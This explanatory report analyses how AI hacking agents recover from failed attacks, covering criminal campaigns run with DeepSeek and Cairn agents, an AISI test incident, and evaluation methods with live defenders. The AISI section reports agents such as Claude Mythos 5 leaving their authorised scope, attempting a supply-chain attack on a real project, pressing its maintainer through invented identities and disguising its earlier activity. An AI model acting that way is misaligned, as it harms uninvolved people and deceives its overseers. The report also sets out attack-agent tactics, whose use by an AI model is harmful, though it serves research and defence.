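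Unit 42's report refers to "the three successful exploitations", but it also confirms that the commands ran on 11 other systems, which would make 14. The smaller number may cover only the thefts of data. Both are minimums, because the operator deleted a file listing an unknown number of further targets. Unit 42 also says that the operator tried to exploit over 460 targets, but this total combines the agent's attacks with the manual ones, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate for either.

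Unit 42's description of the agent's work has similar problems. It counts one vulnerable Langflow server, but the agent's notes refer to three. Unit 42 also writes in its summary that the agent's research led it to all seven flaws in the campaign. However, Unit 42's list marks five of them as manual, and one of the other two is the Langflow flaw, which the agent had abandoned before doing the research. The session log is better evidence of what the agent did than the summary.

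### How close the agent came to succeeding

Unit 42 concludes that "the margin of failure was narrow", because only the targets' settings prevented a break-in and less careful owners would have been vulnerable. By that reasoning, almost any failed attack would be a near miss, since something about the target usually stops it. The margin depends on how many installations had the necessary settings, and the session provides little information about that.

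The agent had scanned too few installations to know whether its approach was hopeless. If the 50 or so in its last scan were typical of the 25,209 in China, finding no open forms among them is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with anywhere from none to about 6% of the installations (roughly 1,500) having one. If the true share were 1%, a scan of 50 would find none about 60% of the time, while a scan of 500 would almost certainly find at least one.

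Unit 42 also says the agent did hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in minutes. That estimate seems too high for a process that sampled 100 addresses and checked the versions of about 40. The speed still matters because the agent lost little time by choosing the wrong product, while a person could have spent days preparing the attack.

### More than 1,200 online shops

The second campaign became public on 19 October 2026. Snorre Fagerland described his research for the security company NorForge in *Inside Cairn* (2026), and the Reuters journalist Raphael Satter identified some of the victims in *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*. Fagerland had found more than 20 unprotected control panels for Cairn, an open-source system that coordinates several agents working towards one goal. He attributes 14 of the panels to one Chinese-speaking attacker or group.

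Like Intentest, Cairn keeps a record of facts and intentions, and each project has a starting point and a goal. All the agents on a project can read the facts, so one agent can use what another has found. The operator can add hints to the record.

The attacker did much of the planning in advance. An automated process supplied the targets, and a typical task described them as real online shops in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia, with substantial traffic and a working order process. According to Satter, the instructions on how to break in were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. The agents had to gain lasting control of a shop's website, and Fagerland thinks the attacker meant to make money from that control later.

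From 25 September to mid-October, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites, around 55 a day, and succeeded at more than 100, or about 8%. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) reports a success rate of roughly one in ten for the panels Fagerland found, which belonged to three groups with different aims. Lowyat.NET's *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* counts 1,269 projects on the panels, 1,139 of them from the Chinese-speaking attacker.

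Successful break-ins took about 23 hours on average, according to Satter and Help Net Security. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* instead describes this figure as the time agents spent on a site before breaking in or moving on. An average for successes doesn't show how long failed attempts lasted, which would help show whether agents gave up too early. At least one project ran for more than five days, so the system could keep working on a target for days.

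Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or $50 per successful break-in. The estimate doesn't come from the attacker's bills. iXBT's Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026) puts the average cost of a project at about $5, including the failed and abandoned ones. Most of the $50 therefore paid for failures. They would account for more than 90% of the spending if every attempt cost the same, and over two thirds even if a success cost five times as much as a failure.

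### How many break-ins are confirmed

Satter identified the victims by reviewing the attacker's activity in Cairn. They included the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins.

- Deere said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information.
- SharkNinja said the attack had hit a separate site that carried only product support information.
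- Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a site run by one of its suppliers.

Two smaller businesses also acknowledged break-ins, and the other listed victims didn't reply. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the attackers took, if any.

Four companies acknowledged an incident and a fifth was looking into one. The total of more than 100 comes from the attacker's panels, where the agents recorded their own results. Agents invented logins in 2025, so some of these successes could also be false. Software can test automatically whether it controls a website, but Satter doesn't say how many of the successes anyone tested.

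The panels also contained stolen logins and other secrets. According to the iXBT report, a scanning tool confirmed that 11% of them were valid. Some of the others may have been real secrets that had expired or that the tool can't test.

The break-ins also completed only part of an intrusion. Control of a website gives an attacker initial access, whereas The Last Ones requires an agent to continue through a network for 32 steps. SharkNinja's support site and the Cummins supplier's site may have been far from anything valuable. The 8% success rate for entering shops is weak evidence of how often the same agents could reach a company's main systems.

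### A way round a dead end

Satter describes one case in which the agents recovered from a failed approach. They found no weaknesses in a large company's main public application, so they searched digital records for other systems connected to the company. This led them to a control panel open to the internet, where they found a subtle flaw. After hours of trial and error, they reported using it to run commands on the server. Fagerland said such solutions weren't straightforward to come up with.

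The agents recovered by pivoting from the application to the control panel and, once they had found the flaw, by repeatedly adjusting their attack. They also kept the same victim throughout, unlike the DeepSeek agent in May, which switched victims each time. However, the success is the agents' own claim, and Satter doesn't name the company or say that it confirmed the break-in. Fagerland presumably chose the case because it impressed him, and agents may have made equally sensible changes of direction in many of the roughly 1,100 failed attempts.

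It's also uncertain whether the agents thought of the new route themselves, because an operator can add hints. Satter's account suggests very little human involvement, and a person running 1,200 projects would have had little time to guide each one. A log of the hints for this project would show whether the operator suggested the route.

Help Net Security reports that Amazon studied another Cairn campaign, which began on 8 September 2026 and targeted universities in East Asia. The operator had supplied only a list of addresses and a goal. At one university, the agents spent about 16 hours on a single machine without getting in. They then collected about 80 real user names and spent more than six hours on over 30,000 failed login attempts. After that, they turned to a medical imaging application and found a previously unknown vulnerability. They went from studying the application to being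 able to place files on its server in about 11 minutes, and gained full control in a later session.

The agents recovered in the sense that they kept looking after each route failed. But nothing in the report suggests that they learned anything about the imaging application in the first 22 hours. If they had started with that application, they might have broken in within an hour. The 23-hour average for the shops could also include long periods spent on the wrong part of a site. If so, the order in which agents search would matter as much as their ability to repair errors.

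### Targets, attempts and agents

The two campaigns differed in several ways, so their results can't show why one succeeded more often. The easiest difference to check is the number of attempts. In the second campaign, more than 1,200 attempts produced about 100 successes, a rate of about 8%. In the May session, the agent found four to six servers running a vulnerable version, depending on whether Unit 42's count or the agent's is right for Langflow. If the agent had had the same 8% chance with each server as with each shop, it would still have failed on all of them 60% to 70% of the time. The lack of success in May is therefore weak evidence that the agent was worse.

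If each of the 50 installations in the last scan counts as an attempt with an 8% chance of success, the chance of no success would be only about 1%. But the DeepSeek agent's scan isn't comparable to a Cairn project, because the scan checked many targets for one opening, while a project may spend a day trying different ways into a single shop.

The task probably explains much of that difference. The agent in May first chose a flaw and then looked for systems that had it, so when the settings blocked the attack, it could change the victim or the flaw. Each Cairn project started with a particular shop and allowed any way in, so the agents couldn't switch to an easier victim and had to look for another route into the same one. A large shop may have several connected systems, and the agents need a flaw in only one of them. For example, if five separate routes each offer a 2% chance, an agent that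 tries them all has almost a 10% chance of getting in.

Help Net Security reports that Unit 42 later studied a different group, with suspected links to China, that ran 25 Cairn operations against semiconductor, defence and civil society organisations and breached 10 of them. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between this 40% breach rate and the shops' 8%. The flaws were mostly weak passwords, login bypasses and old known vulnerabilities, so these organisations may have been easier to enter. The operators may also have used better models or spent longer on each target, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the targets alone.

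It is harder to tell how much the agents themselves contributed. Both campaigns seem to have used DeepSeek models, though Unit 42 doesn't give the version. Fagerland suspected, from the name of a software component on the panels, that the attacker in the second campaign was running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an inexpensive model, in Claude Code. The campaigns were at least four months apart, and Cairn's shared record may have helped agents build on one another's discoveries. Any of these could have improved recovery. But the agent in May diagnosed both of its failures correctly, so better diagnosis alone wouldn't have given it an open form to attack.

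The Cairn panels could provide better evidence than this comparison because they record facts and intentions for both successful and failed projects. A researcher could take shops of similar size and compare how often agents changed routes in successful and failed projects, how long they waited before switching, and whether the new route used anything learned from the old one. If agents made just as many well-judged route changes in the failed projects, the break-ins would be due more to the shops' weaknesses than to the agents' ability to recover.

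## Test agents that acted against real systems when stuck

An agent that runs out of ways into its target may look for one on systems it has no permission to touch. This happened during AISI's own tests in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet while trying to solve a cyber range. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. (OpenAI's test agents also broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that month, in a separate incident.)

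### The runs and their outcome

AISI was comparing a new range with an existing one, using 122 runs across seven models. In each run, an agent had to break into simulated networks and retrieve a hidden string. AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. The agents could therefore reach outside systems without escaping the test environment, and AISI found no attempt to escape.

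In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software that someone else makes. It tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project that had nothing to do with the test, and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone objected in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduces AISI's 34.5-hour timeline of the run.

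The maintainer rejected the code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student in Texas had warned the maintainer, and that the agent then tried to discredit him. In another attempt, the agent briefly had access to an isolated environment where a suspicious outsider had opened its code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful.

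The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. Its security team noticed the activity on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended all the runs within about an hour of the alert. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

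### What came before the unsanctioned actions

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 turned to the outside project after its initial attempts on the range failed. According to AISI, the challenge was hard, and the agent, which had not been told to deceive anyone, kept pursuing the goal through whatever routes it could find.

In some runs, AISI had also made a mistake in the task prompt that led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the intended limits, so it could only stop or go outside them. AISI says the mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI's summary of the incident doesn't compare the rates of unsanctioned actions with and without the faulty prompt, so it doesn't show how much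 the mistake mattered.

The prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but gave no rules for using the internet (OpenAI, 2026). AISI says such rules hadn't seemed necessary for models that developers had trained to behave as intended. It still classed GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions as unsanctioned, because the task didn't require them and they involved real accounts and services outside the range.

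Outside experts disagree about how much of this to blame on the set-up. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She thinks talk of agents going rogue hides the human decisions that made the incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several developers have taken unauthorised routes when they looked useful. The set-up made the actions possible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because 112 of the 122 runs had the same internet access and produced no unsanctioned actions.

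### The same behaviour as recovery

When Mythos 5 looked for another way in, it behaved much like the Cairn agents when they switched from a large company's main application to its control panel. Like them, it recognised a dead end, widened the search and kept adjusting its new approach, so by the same standard it was recovering. But the Cairn agents had no permission to attack anything, while AISI had authorised Mythos 5 to attack one set of networks and it went beyond them.

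Mythos 5 diagnosed the problem poorly, though, deciding that the maintainer was a fictional character in the exercise. In a follow-up investigation for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues asked it directly whether the maintainer was real and catalogued the bad arguments in its answers (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). One argument, in 34% of responses, was that an exercise has to be solvable. Another, in 26%, was that every other way in looked blocked. Both assume that the outside project was part of the exercise, which is what they were supposed to prove. Mythos 5 treated being stuck as a reason to think the outside route was allowed, when it should have considered that the task might be faulty.

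The agent's notes made this harder to correct. When the scaffold compressed the record of this run, the summary used words such as "persona" for real people, which presented a wrong guess as fact.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They resumed the run from a neutrally worded summary and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. A simulator supplied the replies so that nothing reached the internet. With 16 statements, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 samples, counting preparation for an attack as continuing. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25.

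Missing information therefore can't be the main explanation. With about four or more added statements, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it didn't act on that judgement during the task. Five of the other six models compared showed a similar but generally smaller gap between judgement and action. For some of them, the gap nearly disappeared when the researchers reworded the question.

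Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. All the invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that let the agent continue. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability is an unlikely cause. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions helped them finish tasks, but acknowledge that they had no access to the training and that their evidence is indirect. They also rely on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives the models' behaviour. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate review.

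### Why ten runs give no firm rate

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included unsanctioned actions, which leaves one such run for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

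If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 10% to 36% for Mythos 5 and almost zero to 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models averaged about nine runs each. A model as likely as Mythos 5 to act this way would still get through nine runs without doing so about 12% of the time.

The runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions used access that another developer's agent had left in public. Only some runs had the faulty prompt, so the 21% averages over different conditions. The count of 19 actions is even less useful as a rate, because most came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

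Later experiments include many more runs, but they measure something different. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point in the transcript, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated challenges, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts, and ran each model on each one two to five times. The table shows how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, as a share of runs, and the main reason found in its reasoning when it didn't.

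| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
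| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5's rate was 21% over whole runs, 60% in challenges that started after failures, and 83% from a chosen point in a run that had already gone wrong. These figures are consistent with repeated failure making such behaviour more likely, but they don't prove it, because the tests differ in many other ways. Proving it would require giving the same challenges to agents with and without a history of failed attempts.

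Several of the low rates are also uncertain. Opus 4.8 ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs, so it might have gone further with more context. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that their alignment was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether this made them behave better. GPT-6 Astra's rate may instead be too high. It stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so it might act differently if it thought the targets were real.

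The reasons for stopping matter because agents can learn to overcome practical obstacles. If GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it couldn't see how to carry out the attack, a version that was better at recovering from errors might have gone ahead. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why the attack rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. As these models get better at recovering, they may therefore breach scope more often unless they also get better at respecting limits.

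### Scoring recovery and scope separately

Most evaluations of attack agents record whether the agent retrieved the hidden string. An agent that spends 34 hours trying to deceive a stranger and never gets the string would score the same as one that gave up after ten minutes, or one that stopped and reported that the task seemed impossible. Stopping to report this was probably the best response to AISI's faulty prompt. Rewarding persistence or the number of new routes tried would be worse, because the deceptive agent would rank highest.

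Suppose two models each retrieve the string in 40 of 100 runs. The first never leaves the authorised networks, but the second attacks a third party in 30 runs, and 10 of those attacks lead to the string. An estimate of what a criminal could do with the second model should include those 10 successes, because a criminal would not have to stay within the authorised networks. Someone deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised needs to know about all 30 attacks. The 10 successes also provide little evidence of whether the model could have solved the range as designed.

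Evaluators also have to decide where a breach begins. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) counts an attack once an agent creates a fake identity, influences a human reviewer or delivers malicious code, because each of these affects outsiders. Investigating an outside project doesn't count. Järviniemi and colleagues found that every model they tested often did this, so a stricter rule would flag much ordinary research. If evaluators recorded the furthest stage an agent reached and what had failed just before, they could see whether breaches follow failed attempts.

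Agents can also breach scope when they aren't stuck. OpenAI describes a test by Irregular in which a set-up mistake connected the models to the internet, although their instructions ruled this out. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real one, apparently without realising. The model went out of scope but showed no sign of recovering from an error, and an evaluation with a single score would have recorded the run as an ordinary success or failure.

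## Tests that can be reset and intrusions that cannot

AISI could stop its July runs, but it couldn't take back the messages its agents had already sent to real people. Evaluators rarely face this problem because when an agent breaks something in a simulated network, they restore the network from a copy before the next run. Such a failure is resettable, and it uses up only time and tokens. An irreversible failure has consequences, such as detection or a lockout, that remain after the agent starts again. Most of the evidence on recovery comes from tests in which every failure is resettable, so it probably overstates how often agents would recover in a monitored network.

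### What tests forgive

Evaluators allow for failed runs by giving an agent several tries. Fang et al. and Singer et al., for example, counted one success in five tries as enough. An attacker whose failed first try alerts defenders may not get four more under the same conditions.

Most tests also do not penalize errors within a run. AISI acknowledges that the ranges it used to test Claude Mythos Preview lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would trigger security alerts. An agent could scan the same machines repeatedly without consequence. AISI therefore "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Sperisen and colleagues at RAND reached a similar view after their own retest and want evaluations to include defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They warn that such tests cost much more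 to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, ran endpoint protection, software on each machine that looks for suspicious activity and blocks it. But Help Net Security notes that the range had no security team and that neither people nor AI systems responded to incidents. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove that a model could evade a capable security team. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given such a team a long time to notice it. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, Haigh thinks these attacks would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time.

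The missing penalties matter only for some errors. PentestGPT's 47 rounds of password guessing would have been just as harmless in a real attack, because an agent that already has the scrambled passwords can test its guesses on its own machine. But the agent that spent about ten rounds guessing logins sent its guesses to the target, and many real systems would have locked the account.

### Failures that outlast a restart

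| Failure | What happens | What a fresh start doesn't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The owner or its security software notices the intruder | Surprise, since the owner can now change passwords and watch for a return |
| Locked account | The system blocks a login after too many wrong passwords or suspicious use | The stolen login, for a while or for good |
| Crashed service | A faulty attack brings down the program that the agent was trying to enter | The way in, until someone restarts the program and perhaps asks why it crashed |
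| Lost access | The agent's connection to a captured machine breaks | The position inside the network, if the original way in has closed |
| Exposure of the operator | Outsiders find the attacker's files, accounts or identity | Secrecy, possibly for every target at once |

Some of these failures are partly reversible, since locked accounts often reopen and crashed programs usually restart, but the attention they attract often does lasting damage to the attack.

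In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) of Horizon3.ai repeatedly ran NodeZero, the automated penetration tester their company sells, against an eight-machine version of GOAD protected by Microsoft Defender XDR. They didn't fully reset the test between runs, so alerts piled up until Defender classed the machines as high-risk. It then began automatically blocking accounts, cutting machines off from the network and stopping NodeZero's attempts to steal logins and move between machines. Several runs in a row produced almost no results.

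Prinos and Brush then added a clean-up stage that closes the alerts, reconnects the machines and resets their risk scores. This suited their purpose of comparing agents that configure the defences. But a real network keeps its alerts, so an intruder on a fifth attempt may face security software that has already reacted to the first four. Prinos and Brush don't report how many failed attempts there were before the product intervened.

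Detection is also far from certain. Prinos and Brush cite a study in which the detection rules of three security products covered only about half of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue. Another study they cite found that analysts received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which about 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, came from real attacks. The Cairn agents that attacked an East Asian university made over 30,000 failed login attempts and still broke in later.

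### The agent that published its operator's files

The DeepSeek agent from the May session caused its operator's worst known failure while doing what the operator had asked. Unit 42 found that the agent had responded to a Telegram command from the operator by starting a file server in the operator's home folder instead of a separate one. Anyone who found the server could read the settings of the operator's AI tools, the keys to paid services, the attack programs, the target lists and the agent's session logs.

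Unit 42 concludes that the exposure was unintentional because the operator had been careful elsewhere, for example by emptying the folders of attack code after using them and stopping Codex from storing its conversations.

The server started and the files were available, so the output showed no error that would have prompted the agent to check its work. An evaluator who scored the task by whether the server worked would have recorded a success. The agent that built a website in the wrong folder made a similar mistake, but that was in a test, and the only result was one failed run. In the intrusion, the operator could replace the keys and move to another server, but could not retrieve what Unit 42 had already copied.

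Unit 42 argues that autonomous agents create a new kind of risk for attackers, because this agent left evidence that manual work would not have produced. That is fair for this case, but how often it happens is unknown, because researchers mostly learn about such campaigns when operators make mistakes. The Cairn control panels and the server that ran exploit_agent, for example, were open to outsiders. People also left servers exposed long before they used agents.

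### The value of a retry

A small calculation shows how much free retries can inflate a success rate. The numbers are illustrative. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds and $q$ the chance that a failed attempt ends the operation. The agent gets another attempt only if the last one failed without ending the operation, which has probability $x = (1-p)(1-q)$. With up to $m$ attempts, the chance of success is

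$$P = p\,\frac{1-x^m}{1-x}$$

The table uses ten attempts in two of its columns and no limit in the other.

| Chance that a failure ends the operation | $p$ = 0.2, ten attempts | $p$ = 0.2, no limit | $p$ = 0.4, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 100% | 99% |
| 10% | 69% | 71% | 87% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 57% |

An agent that succeeds on one attempt in five has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts if the test is reset after each failure. In an intrusion where half of its failures end the operation, that chance falls to about a third.

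The column with no limit on attempts is relevant to tests with large budgets. When failures have no consequences, an agent that keeps trying will eventually succeed. When each failure has even a 10% chance of ending the operation, no budget can raise the chance of success above 71%, and the agent is already close to that after ten attempts. Any part of the gains AISI measured at 50 or 100 million tokens that came from repeated attempts may therefore shrink against a target that reacts.

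The chance $p$ that an attempt succeeds also matters more when failures can be fatal. Doubling $p$ from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 10 percentage points to the overall success rate when no failure is fatal and 24 points when half are. An evaluator who only runs resettable tests will therefore underrate a careful agent compared with a persistent one.

The formula treats every failure as equally dangerous, but in Prinos and Brush's study, alerts accumulated. If the risk starts at 10% and rises by 10 points with each failure, the chance of success over ten attempts is 53%, compared with 69% if the risk stays at 10%. The formula also leaves out two possibilities: an agent can learn from its failures, which would raise the chance of success, and a defender can notice a step that works, which would lower it.

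### Tests with a defender

A few groups began adding defenders to their tests in 2026. *ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested four attack systems, all using Claude Opus 4.7, on two Windows machines, starting after the attacker had got in. After each round of the attack, a language model defender read the system logs, and another model judged whether the defender had caught the attacker. The weak defender had noisy logs and no detection rules. The medium one had clean logs and four rules, and the strong one also had information about the attacker's usual methods.

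| Attack system | Weak defender | Medium defender | Strong defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and Zhu's own system | 94% | 77% | 52% |
| Claude Code | 94% | 63% | 37% |
| PentestGPT, with a person running its commands | 70% | 41% | 12% |
| Aurora, which writes the whole attack in advance | 84% | 20% | 0% |

Each figure covers 100 runs, 20 in each of five scenarios. Aurora can't change its plan during an attack. Against the weak defender, it succeeded in all 80 runs of the four ordinary scenarios but in only 4 of 20 runs of the fifth, where the researchers had blocked the main route beforehand. The other systems could look for another route, and Claude Code succeeded in 16 of its 20 runs of that scenario.

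An agent that has to find its way round an obstacle gives the defender more chances to detect it. Runs in the same blocked-route scenario took four to six rounds, compared with two or three in the other scenarios, and accounted for almost all of the weak defender's correct detections. Against the strong defender, Claude Code's successes in this scenario fell from 16 to 5, and those of Zheng and Zhu's system from 18 to 6. In the simplest scenario, stealing logins, the two systems' successes fell less, from 20 each to 12 and 14.

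Zheng and Zhu also measured recovery directly, which few researchers do. After changing its route, their system completed the subgoal it was working on 66% of the time. That rate fell to 31% without its library of ready-made actions, and to 19% in a version that merged planning and execution and no longer received the judge's feedback. Because the last version changed two things at once, the effect of losing the feedback alone is unclear.

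Their test is still lenient. When the defender catches a step, the attacker loses that round's gains and can't use the same actions again, but the run continues. The judge also tells Zheng and Zhu's system what evidence gave it away, but tells Claude Code only whether it succeeded. Real intruders don't get such explanations from defenders, and this feedback may account for some of the system's 15-point lead over Claude Code against the strong defender. All four systems would presumably do worse if detection ended the run.

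*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) put language-model defenders into larger networks. Attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time on the undefended versions and 0% to 55% on the defended ones. On a simulated military network, the defender contained the attack within 48 minutes, before the attacker had taken any of the 15 machines. On a company network, the attacker still got in, but the defender tripled the time it needed and reduced the number of captured machines by 45%.

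*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, reports 20 contests between attacking and defending agents. Claude Opus 4.6 was always the attacker, and the defender had a 30-minute head start. All ten attacks on the company network succeeded, capturing between 2 and 12 machines. In eight of the ten, the attacker took over the defender's tool for managing the machines and used it to control them. All ten attacks on the military network failed or ended in stalemate.

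The network, rather than the defenders, may explain those ten failures. Each contest lasted about six hours, but an earlier attacker with no opponent had needed about 48 hours in total to take over the military network completely, compared with 4 hours for the company one. Balassone and colleagues say that more time wouldn't have helped because the attackers had run out of ideas and were repeating the same scans well before the end. An undefended run of the same length would show whether the defender caused this failure to recover. The company behind most of this work also sells one of the defending models it tested.

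*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports that defenders reduced attackers' success rates to between 0% and 55%, but the follow-up says they reduced the rates by 0% to 55%. The difference is large, so anyone quoting the numbers should check the results for each network.

Methods for scoring an agent's noise without a live defender are less developed. *StealthBench* (2026) tests how well language models can judge whether an agent's run was stealthy, using signs such as leaked logins and bursts of alerts. It has only 11 runs and doesn't check whether real security products would have noticed them. Irregular does test agents on evading detection, and GPT-6 Astra did about as well as its predecessor.

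### The case for counting cheap retries

Some attackers can fail and try again. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports that in 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted ten web challenges modelled on real incidents and solved nine. On three of the nine, the agents succeeded in only 30% to 60% of runs, but Wiz Research and Irregular counted these as solved because a run cost about $2 and four or five runs were usually enough. At a 30% success rate, five independent runs have an 83% chance of at least one success.

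They prefer to measure cost per success, which is under $7 if each run costs $2 and 30% of runs succeed. They argue that this is the relevant measure for attackers who can target many systems, "retry without consequence" and need to succeed only occasionally.

Having many targets can make up for irreversible failures. If an attacker tries ten similar organisations once each, with an independent 20% chance of success at each, the chance of getting into at least one is 89%, even if every failure permanently locks the attacker out of that organisation. Ten such attempts at a single target that allows retries would give the same chance.

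AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (February 2026) describes an attacker who worked this way. A Russian-speaking person or small group, apparently after money, used commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, they accessed more than 600 FortiGate devices, which protect the edge of company networks, in more than 55 countries. They got in through weak passwords on exposed devices, without exploiting any flaws in them. When they met stronger defences, AWS says, they "simply moved on to softer targets".

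AWS found that the attackers couldn't debug failed exploits or find creative ways round obstacles, and their notes recorded repeated failures against patched services and closed ports. They still took complete sets of login data from several organisations. Weak recovery limited which victims they could reach, but plenty remained. However, people directed this campaign, so it is better evidence about the economics of attacking many targets than about how agents recover. AWS doesn't report how many devices the attackers tried, so neither the success rate nor the cost per success is known. A success rate of 8% was enough for the agents that attacked more than 1,200 online shops.

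Wiz Research and Irregular acknowledge that cost per success leaves out the cost of building the agent, adapting it to a target and paying anyone who supervises it. When the agents had to search a whole domain instead of a single site, they solved fewer challenges and the cost rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

They also say that four or five runs are unlikely to raise monitoring alarms, but they don't report testing this. In a real investigation they describe, an agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour without finding the way in that a person found in about five minutes. Five such runs would total around 2,500 calls, which a well-monitored target would have a good chance of noticing.

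### Which attackers can afford to fail

Cost per success is a suitable measure for attacks by criminals who will accept any victim, and for work that attackers can do in private. Someone who wants to exploit a known flaw can install the same software and practise on it. The penalty-free retries in *ExploitGym* and *ExploitBench* are therefore realistic for building an exploit, but not for launching it against someone else's system.

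An espionage group that wants one ministry's files, or a saboteur targeting one power plant, cannot switch to another victim. The relevant figure for them is the chance that a single operation succeeds before anyone stops it, and best-of-several scores overstate that chance. A ransomware gang is only partly limited in this way. It can choose among thousands of companies, but once inside one it may need days to reach the important systems, and it loses that work if it is caught.

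The risk of exposing the operator also limits attackers with many targets, because it accumulates with each one. If each target carries a 1% chance of exposing the operator, a campaign against 100 targets has a 63% chance of exposing them at least once. A criminal who can buy new accounts and servers may be more willing to accept that risk than an intelligence service that wants to stay hidden.

According to Help Net Security, Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. This fits the argument based on easy retries. Because the estimate covers many targets, it can be true even if the same models would usually fail against any particular well-monitored company.

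AISI plans to test agents from outside and inside the next version of Zero Energy, according to Mathur, and it has said that future ranges will include active monitoring and real-time response. Before then, if the endpoint protection in Zero Energy logged its alerts, AISI could count how many of the 23 successful runs reached the goal before the first serious alert. A team that responded immediately to every serious alert would have stopped the other runs, so this count would give a rough lower bound on how many attacks would succeed against a watchful owner.
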